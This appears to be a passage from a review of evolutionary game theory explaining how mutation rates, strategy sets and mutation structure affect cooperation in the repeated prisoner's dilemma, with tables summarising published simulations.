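The mutation rate also changes which strategies are most common. When the cost of cooperation is half the benefit and the mutation rate is 0.0001, most players never cooperate after a defection and cooperate with probability c/b or less after cooperation. These strategies resemble ALLD and reciprocate too little to make cooperating with them worthwhile. At a mutation rate of 0.01, generous strategies like GTFT are more common.

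The same pattern appears when only ALLD, GTFT and ALLC are available, which makes the causes easier to trace. With c = 0.7, q = 0.1 and 100 players, the results are:

| Mutation rate | Typical population | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A third of each strategy | 0.57 |
| 0.025 to 0.06 | Mostly GTFT | About 0.9 |
| Below 0.004 | Almost entirely ALLD | Close to 0 |

The valley arises because frequent mutation keeps supplying defectors with players to exploit. In an equal mixture of the three strategies, ALLD earns 0.37, GTFT earns 0.18 and ALLC loses 0.03. Defectors therefore do best until mutation is rare enough for selection to remove most of the ALLC players.

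### Why some mutation helps

A moderate mutation rate helps GTFT both replace ALLD and keep out ALLC. In the three-strategy case, GTFT earns less than ALLD until more than 27 of the 100 players use it. A single GTFT player among defectors has a 1 in 225,000 chance of taking over. The chance rises to about 1 in 410 with ten GTFT players and 1 in 8 with twenty.

The rare-mutation limit assumes that every invasion starts from one copy. But at a mutation rate of 0.03, one new GTFT player appears per generation on average, so while nearly everyone else defects, about three are present at any time. By chance, their number can rise close to 27 within a few generations. At a rate of 0.004, a new GTFT player appears only every seven or eight generations, and the previous one's imitators have usually died out by then.

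Once GTFT is common, mutation protects it against ALLC by introducing defectors. The two strategies are neutral only if no defectors are present. Against a defector, GTFT loses 0.07 per round and ALLC loses 0.7, so a single defector among 100 players puts each GTFT player about 0.006 ahead of each ALLC player. With β = 10, ALLC is about 80 times less likely than a neutral mutant to replace GTFT, as long as one defector is always present. The protection also strengthens to some extent if ALLC becomes more common, because defectors then earn more and their number rises.

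When mutations are very rare, neither effect operates, and the three-strategy formula gives ALLD 99.95 per cent of the time.

Tkadlec and colleagues consider another explanation, based on rock-paper-scissors games, in which raising one strategy's payoff can eventually make it less common. By analogy, mutation might reduce defection by helping defectors. They think this does not fully explain their results, because the three strategies do not form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. ALLD and GTFT are each the best reply to themselves, and GTFT and ALLC are neutral relative to each other.

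In further simulations, players sometimes played a random strategy without adopting it, so others could not copy the deviation. This also produced a valley and a hump, but cooperation increased less. With the three strategies and a cost of 0.6, such deviations could replace mutation and still lead to high cooperation. With a cost of 0.7, they never raised cooperation above one half. Variation therefore helps partly by changing what players earn, even if nobody can copy it. The weaker effect fits the first of the two causes, because the number of GTFT players can grow towards 27 only if others copy them.

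The pattern also appears beyond reactive strategies. If players respond to both players' last moves, the best mutation rates are slightly higher, between 0.03 and 0.05. The pattern also holds for the 65,536 non-random strategies that remember two rounds. However, populations with these two-round strategies cooperate at both low and intermediate mutation rates if cooperators give up very little, and defect at both if cooperators give up a lot. This may be why several earlier studies that varied the mutation rate found no benefit, since many of them used payoffs that favoured cooperation even when mutations were rare.

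### What mutation can do without chance

In an infinitely large population there is no drift, but mutation can still end defection by supplying a strategy faster than selection removes it. Suppose that a rare mutant strategy declines at rate d and catches up with ALLD at a share x*. If mutation adds m to its share per generation, its share x changes at a rate of about

m − d × x × (1 − x/x*).

The second part is largest at x = x*/2, where it equals d × x*/4. If m is greater than this, the mutant strategy grows past its threshold even without random drift. For ALLD and TFT in the ten-round game with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, a mutation rate of about 0.0014 is enough.

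In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) examine the endless oscillations that mutation can produce among ALLD, costly TFT and ALLC in an infinite population. Without mutation, ALLD takes over. In one example with mutation, defectors almost disappear between brief spikes.

Such cycles occur at arbitrarily small mutation rates if TFT's cost is also suitably small. They occur when all mutations are equally likely, and also when only one of the six possible mutations between strategies is allowed, whichever one it is, so ALLD does not have to mutate into TFT. This is possible because TFT's share in an infinite population can become tiny without reaching zero, whereas in a finite population the last TFT player would soon disappear. For some combinations of cost and mutation rate, a state close to pure defection is also stable, and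 the outcome depends on where the population starts.

Neutral strategies can also spread by mutation alone. Lindgren and Verendel (2013) show this in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, where the game has a fixed number of rounds and the population is infinite. In their first set of strategies, each strategy cooperates conditionally up to a certain round and then defects. They prove that, with this set, defection from the first round is stable if the mutation rate is low enough.

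Lindgren and Verendel's second set of strategies adds "Followers", which defect in the first round but then respond to cooperation, and "Convincers", which cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the other player does. Among defectors, Followers earn the same as defectors, so mutation slowly raises their share until Convincers can profit from them. In a ten-round example, cooperation returns repeatedly at a mutation rate of about 1 in 4,000, while with the first set it never returns. Lindgren and Verendel call the spread of Followers genetic drift, but their equations contain no chance. Followers spread because mutation steadily produces more of them, whereas in a finite population they could spread by chance.

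As the mutation rate falls, Followers take longer to build up, and the share of the cycle with substantial cooperation falls towards zero. In some games, such as those where the payoff from mutual defection is nearly as high as that from mutual cooperation, the population settles at defection even when Followers are available.

Spichtig and Egas (2019) ask in *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?* whether mutants must favour cooperators directly. They include every non-random strategy for games of up to four rounds and make all mutations equally likely. New mutants then benefit ALLD more than any other strategy. In a three-round game with a very low payoff for mutual defection, the population still cycles at mutation rates of 0.0001 and 0.001. It cooperates more at 0.001 than at 0.00001 or 0.01.

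Neutral strategies are again the cause. Some defectors respond to a first cooperative move by cooperating later, and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects can exploit them. In a population where everyone defects, this strategy gains once the responsive defectors make up about 1 per cent. Spichtig and Egas call the result "exploitative cooperation", since the successful strategy cooperates only to trigger cooperation that it does not return. More cooperation at intermediate mutation rates therefore does not always mean more reciprocity.

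Other results depend on both mutation and chance. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) compares finite and infinite populations of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players. At some mutation rates, an infinite population spirals into a fixed mixture of strategies, but in a finite population random fluctuations keep pushing the composition away from this mixture, which sustains irregular cycles between cooperation and defection.

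The escape from ALLD to GTFT in the three-strategy simulations also depends on chance. With the same payoffs and selection strength, an infinite population with a mutation rate of 0.05 has two stable compositions. One has about 93 per cent ALLD and 5 per cent GTFT, and the other has about 84 per cent GTFT, 12 per cent ALLC and 4 per cent ALLD. A population that starts at ALLD stays near the first, because GTFT would need a share of about 27 per cent to keep growing. Among 100 players, random fluctuations can raise GTFT to that share. The hump at this rate therefore depends on a small population as well as on mutation.

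*Mutation* has a different meaning in some models. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022) report in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* that cooperation spreads across a grid of players once mutation exceeds a certain rate. In their model, mutation changes how often players make mistakes and never introduces a new strategy.

### How often people explore

Tkadlec and colleagues cite *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) as experimental evidence that people often try out strategies at random. They also cite *A comparative analysis of spatial prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2014) for estimated mutation rates far above the range where the rare-mutation limit is accurate.

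Even occasional exploration would exceed these rates. If 100 participants make 25 decisions each and explore at a rate of 1 in 10,000, only one such experiment in four or five would contain any exploratory choices. An experiment with enough random choices to measure is therefore well outside the limit. Genetic mutation is much rarer, but the N² rule is stricter in larger populations. If one individual in a million mutates to a given strategy per generation, neutral takeovers already overlap with other mutations in a population of about 1,000.

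The measured rates do not show that people are in the range best for cooperation. An experimenter sees moves and has to infer strategies from them. Someone who changes a move without copying a more successful neighbour may be exploring, or may be following a conditional strategy the experimenter has not considered. Counting every such change as exploration would make the estimated rate too high. Also, mutation in these models means adopting a new rule for a whole repeated game, which is a larger change than trying a different move once.

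## Which strategies mutation can supply

Mutation helps a population leave defection only if it produces strategies that can spread among defectors. In many models, each mutant gets a random strategy from a short list the researcher chose, so the escape from defection could depend on which strategies are on the list. Researchers have tested this by changing the list and by changing which strategies can mutate into which others.

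### Counting the entries

The best-known list of strategies consists of ALLC, TFT and ALLD, and the first two cooperate with their own kind. Without selection, a population with rare mutations spends a third of its time at each strategy. Players then cooperate in 67 per cent of rounds, although nothing favours cooperation, and weak selection changes this figure only slightly. García and Traulsen therefore call the list biased.

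One proposal is to include every strategy of the same complexity. A strategy that never randomises and depends only on the other player's last move consists of three choices: an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. There are eight such strategies, including STFT, one that cooperates once and then always defects, and one that defects once and then always cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection in all eight strategies produces the same eight, so without selection players cooperate in exactly half of all rounds.

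García and Traulsen compared strategy sets in a population of 20 with selection strength 1 and payoffs R = 3, S = 0, P = 1 and T = 4, which have the same differences as the standard case. They found that using the short list modestly overestimates cooperation. The table gives the share of rounds in which players cooperate when games last ten rounds on average, mutations are rare and nobody makes mistakes.

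| | ALLC, TFT, ALLD | All eight strategies |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 67% | 50% |
| 20 players, β = 1 | 76% | 71% |
| 100 players, β = 1 | 83% | 83% |

With 20 players, the strategy that cooperates once and then always defects takes up 10 per cent of the time, about half as much as ALLD. The strategy that defects once and then always cooperates also makes TFT less durable. When rare, it earns 0.17 less than the TFT players, but because the population is so small, it still takes over with probability 0.017, compared with 0.05 for ALLC. With 100 players, its chance of taking over falls to about one in 100,000, and the two lists give almost the same result.

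The number of cooperative strategies in the set therefore matters most when selection is weak or the population is small. García and Traulsen want researchers to check the three-strategy model's results against an unbiased set of strategies, but they do not reject the model.

### Four strategies, sixteen, or a continuum

Baek and colleagues make the most systematic comparison. They study reactive and memory-one strategies, each with and without randomisation. Memory-one strategies respond to both players' last moves. Mutations are rare, the population has 100 players, and each intended move goes wrong with probability 0.01. The results below are for an intermediate selection strength.

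Opening moves do not matter in their endless game, so the eight strategies reduce to four: ALLD, ALLC, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move. Only TFT has a better than neutral chance of replacing ALLD, at 0.013. Yet the population spends 61.9 per cent of the time at ALLD, compared with 25 per cent without selection. As in the three-strategy cycle with mistakes, ALLC soon replaces TFT and then gives way to ALLD. Removing anti-tit-for-tat would change little. Escape from defection therefore does not depend on including too many cooperators among the possible strategies, but it does not guarantee much cooperation.

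There are 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise. Baek and colleagues calculate their shares at two costs of cooperation:

| | No selection | Low cost | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 6.25% | 26.0% | 7.8% |
| ALLD | 6.25% | 10.9% | 26.6% |

At the low cost, three strategies have a better-than-neutral chance of replacing ALLD: TFT, WSLS, and one that cooperates only after it has exploited the other player. No mutant has such a chance against WSLS. At the higher cost, some strategies can invade WSLS, including ALLD.

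If players can cooperate with any probability between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many strategies, and nobody can calculate every jump between them. Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, introduced a sampling method for this case. The computer starts with a resident strategy, draws a mutant at random from the whole set, and calculates the mutant's fixation probability. With that probability, the mutant becomes the new resident; otherwise the old resident stays. The computer repeats this many times and averages cooperation over the sequence of residents.

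Baek and colleagues apply this method to reactive strategies. At low cost, they find two clusters of long-lasting residents, one near ALLD and one of generous strategies like GTFT. Randomising strategies produce more cooperation than the four fixed ones at this cost, because the fixed set contains no GTFT. At high cost, the fixed set does slightly better because TFT mutants appear sooner and replace defectors more quickly.

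Random sampling of mutants can also protect a strategy that looks unstable. One example cooperates only if the other player exploited it in the last round. With b = 3, c = 1 and very rare mistakes, players of this strategy average 0.5 from one another, while a lone unconditional defector (ALLD) among them averages 1. ALLD would probably replace them easily if it arose, but a mutant drawn at random from all memory-one strategies is almost never exactly ALLD. Nearly every mutant has some chance of cooperating after every outcome, and as mistakes become rarer, such a mutant earns no more than it would among defectors. Baek and colleagues conclude that robustness against mutants generally cannot be judged without knowing which mutants can arise.

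### How often a nearly neutral mutant appears

The same argument applies to ALLD. If mutants are drawn from a list that includes TFT or STFT, a large share of them tie with ALLD. If they are drawn from a continuous set, exact ties have probability zero, and near ties can be rare.

Suppose that a memory-one mutant cooperates with probability r after a defector has exploited it, and with probability s after mutual defection. Against ALLD, no other outcomes occur, and it cooperates in a fraction

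f = s / (1 − r + s)

of rounds. In the standard case, the mutant earns about f less than the defectors, so N × β × f has to be below 1 for it to be close to neutral, which means f below 0.01. If r and s are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, only one mutant in 200 meets this condition.

Mutation supplies many more memory-one strategies with f below 0.01 if mutants often have extreme probabilities. Nowak sets each probability to its minimum in a third of cases, to its maximum in another third, and to a uniform random value otherwise. With his minimum of 0.0001, the share of memory-one mutants with f below 0.01 rises from 0.5 to 22 per cent.

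Nowak's simulations match this calculation. With unbiased mutation, populations reached the maximum payoff in few of the games he tried. With the bias, 1,000 players, a mutation rate of 0.01 and a selection strength of 10, memory-one strategies reached the maximum in all the prisoner's dilemmas. Defecting populations lasted longest when mutations were rare. Nowak attributes this to the wait for TFT-like mutants that can invade as a small cluster. Chance and repeated mutation form the cluster, and selection then spreads it.

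When every probability had to be at its minimum or maximum, the 16 memory-one strategies did not reach the maximum payoff in the prisoner's dilemmas, probably because none of them forgives with an intermediate probability, as GTFT does. But the 65,536 such strategies with a memory of two rounds reached it in every game.

In a donation game whose benefit was only 5 per cent above the cost, the median payoff also rose with population size, from 54 per cent of the maximum with 100 players to 97 per cent with 1,000. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, and Nowak suggests that the variety of strategies in a large population slows this drift.

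Baek and colleagues had also tried mutants that favour extreme probabilities, in the rare-mutation limit. With mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, this hardly raised cooperation. When they reduced the error rate to 0.01 per cent, cooperation rose much more, especially at intermediate costs.

Uniform sampling also makes it harder to compare strategy sets of different sizes. A strategy is similar to ALLD if all its probabilities of cooperating are below 0.05. The chance of drawing such a strategy is one in 20 for unconditional strategies, one in 400 for reactive strategies and one in 160,000 for memory-one strategies. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) found that players with a smaller set can do better than players with a larger one. Nowak describes one of their sampling schemes, which draws two numbers for a player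 and keeps the more extreme one, so that players with less memory can find extreme strategies as easily as those with more.

### Near and distant mutants

So far, which mutant appears has not depended on the strategy it replaces. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examine cases where some mutations are more likely than others. With two strategies and rare mutations, a large enough asymmetry between the two mutation rates can reverse any result at finite selection strength.

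The asymmetry in mutation needed to make two strategies equally common varies enormously. In the standard case with only ALLD and WSLS, ALLD takes up 88 per cent of the time, and the two are equally common if mutations from ALLD to WSLS are 7.4 times as frequent as the reverse. For ALLD and TFT without mistakes, mutations from TFT to ALLD would have to be 4 × 10⁴² times as frequent as the reverse for ALLD to be as common as TFT.

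García and Traulsen's main example uses the eight strategies with three choices each. Under the usual rule, any strategy can mutate into any other. Under their alternative, a mutation changes only one choice, so each strategy has three possible mutants. ALLD can become STFT by changing its reply to cooperation, but needs two changes to become TFT. In their finite games, TFT is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths under the usual rule. Under the alternative rule, ALLD overtakes TFT at a much lower selection strength.

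The standard case with ten-round games shows how large the effect can be:

| | Any mutation | One choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Time at ALLD | 14% | 64% |
| Time at TFT | 82% | 32% |
| Rounds with cooperation | 83% | 34% |
| Mutants before ALLD is replaced | 123 | 300 |
| Mutants before TFT is replaced | 700 | 300 |

Under the alternative rule, a population of defectors can escape only through STFT, which takes over once in 100 attempts. Only about half of these escapes lead to TFT. Many instead lead to the strategy that defects once and then always cooperates. Exploitative mutants soon replace that strategy, and the population returns to ALLD. Fewer mutants also appear before TFT is replaced, because a third of its mutants are ALLC instead of a seventh.

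García and Traulsen found that the mutation rule also mattered in simulations at a higher mutation rate. Their strategies are written as three choices, and they chose changing one choice at a time as a natural mutation rule. Other rules can give stranger results. If two strategies swap positions in their scheme, the most common strategy under strong selection is the one that defects once and then always cooperates. By contrast, the infinite-population cycles of Toupo and colleagues occur under many mutation rules.

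When strategies are continuous, a nearby mutant has slightly different probabilities of cooperating from its parent. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (2023) contrasts adaptive dynamics, which considers only nearby mutants, with Imhof and Nowak's method, which draws mutants from the whole set of strategies.

Neutral drift can lead a population out of defection much sooner if mutants can differ greatly from their parents. ALLD, extortioners and STFT belong to a family of mutually neutral strategies that differ only in p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates. A slightly more cooperative mutant has an advantage only if the residents' p exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 in the standard case. In a population of 100, if mutants can have any p, two thirds of them are above this threshold, and one of these takes over after about 150 mutants on average. If each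 mutant's p differs from its parent's by at most 0.05, drifting from zero to 1/3 takes well over a hundred neutral takeovers, which require more than 13,000 mutants.

According to Nowak's review, Stewart and Plotkin found that local mutations, which produce only nearby strategies, allow a wider range of robust outcomes but make mutual cooperation harder to evolve. Nowak also cites an adaptive-dynamics calculation by LaPorte and colleagues in which the cost of cooperating was one tenth of the benefit. Of 6,561 starting strategies, 28 per cent led to full cooperation, 21 per cent led to full defection, and most of the rest ended elsewhere on the boundary of the strategy set.

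### Removing the ways out

If escape depends on a few strategies, removing them should keep the population at ALLD. The table shows how many mutants appear on average before one replaces ALLD, for the eight strategies in the ten-round game. In every case, the remaining possible mutants of ALLD are equally likely.

| Strategies removed | Any mutation | One choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 300 |
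| TFT | 600 | 300 |
| STFT | 128 | 550,000 |
| TFT and STFT | 1.4 million | 550,000 |

Removing STFT hardly matters when any mutation is possible, because TFT can invade directly. If mutations change only one choice, however, removing STFT leaves almost no route out of defection, even though TFT is still an allowed strategy. The only remaining route is through the strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which earns about 0.1 less than the defectors the whole time it is spreading.

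In shorter games, TFT is a much less useful alternative to STFT. With four rounds on average and 1,000 players, removing STFT eliminates the only practical way to escape from defection under either mutation rule.

Larger strategy sets offer more ways to escape defection. In an endless game with very rare mistakes, three of the other 15 memory-one strategies tie with ALLD as single mutants in an ALLD population. They are TFT, grim trigger (which cooperates only after mutual cooperation), and a strategy that cooperates only after exploiting the other player. The remaining 12 cooperate with a defector in at least half of all rounds. Without the three that tie, escape would therefore depend on mutants that start with a disadvantage of at least c/2. WSLS can still overcome this disadvantage under weak selection when the cost c is low.

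Removing one strategy has even less effect when mutation can create finite automata of any size. García and van Veelen's simulations allowed this, and populations left ALLD without a preset list of neutral mutants.

### Learned strategies

Artificial agents can acquire strategies by learning as well as by imitation. García and Traulsen argue that reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives, should usually avoid a biased list of strategies. The agent's possible strategies follow from a description of the situations and actions, so nobody has to pick them by hand. But García and Traulsen warn that an agent may meet others with a different internal design, whose strategies its own designers did not consider.

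Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, combine Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with evolutionary selection. They test three strategies with a memory of two rounds against ALLD in a population of 100. All three take over every time, which Li and colleagues describe as ten times the neutral expectation. A single neutral mutant would take over 1 per cent of the time, so a neutral expectation of 10 per cent implies about ten initial invaders.

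That difference determines how much TFT depends on drift. With the same payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and selection strength (2), but no mistakes or learning, a single TFT player in an endless game takes over from 99 defectors with probability 0.14, compared with 0.94 for ten TFT players. Starting with ten invaders therefore skips most of the stage at which drift matters, and selection, perhaps helped by learning, can then spread TFT through the rest of the population.
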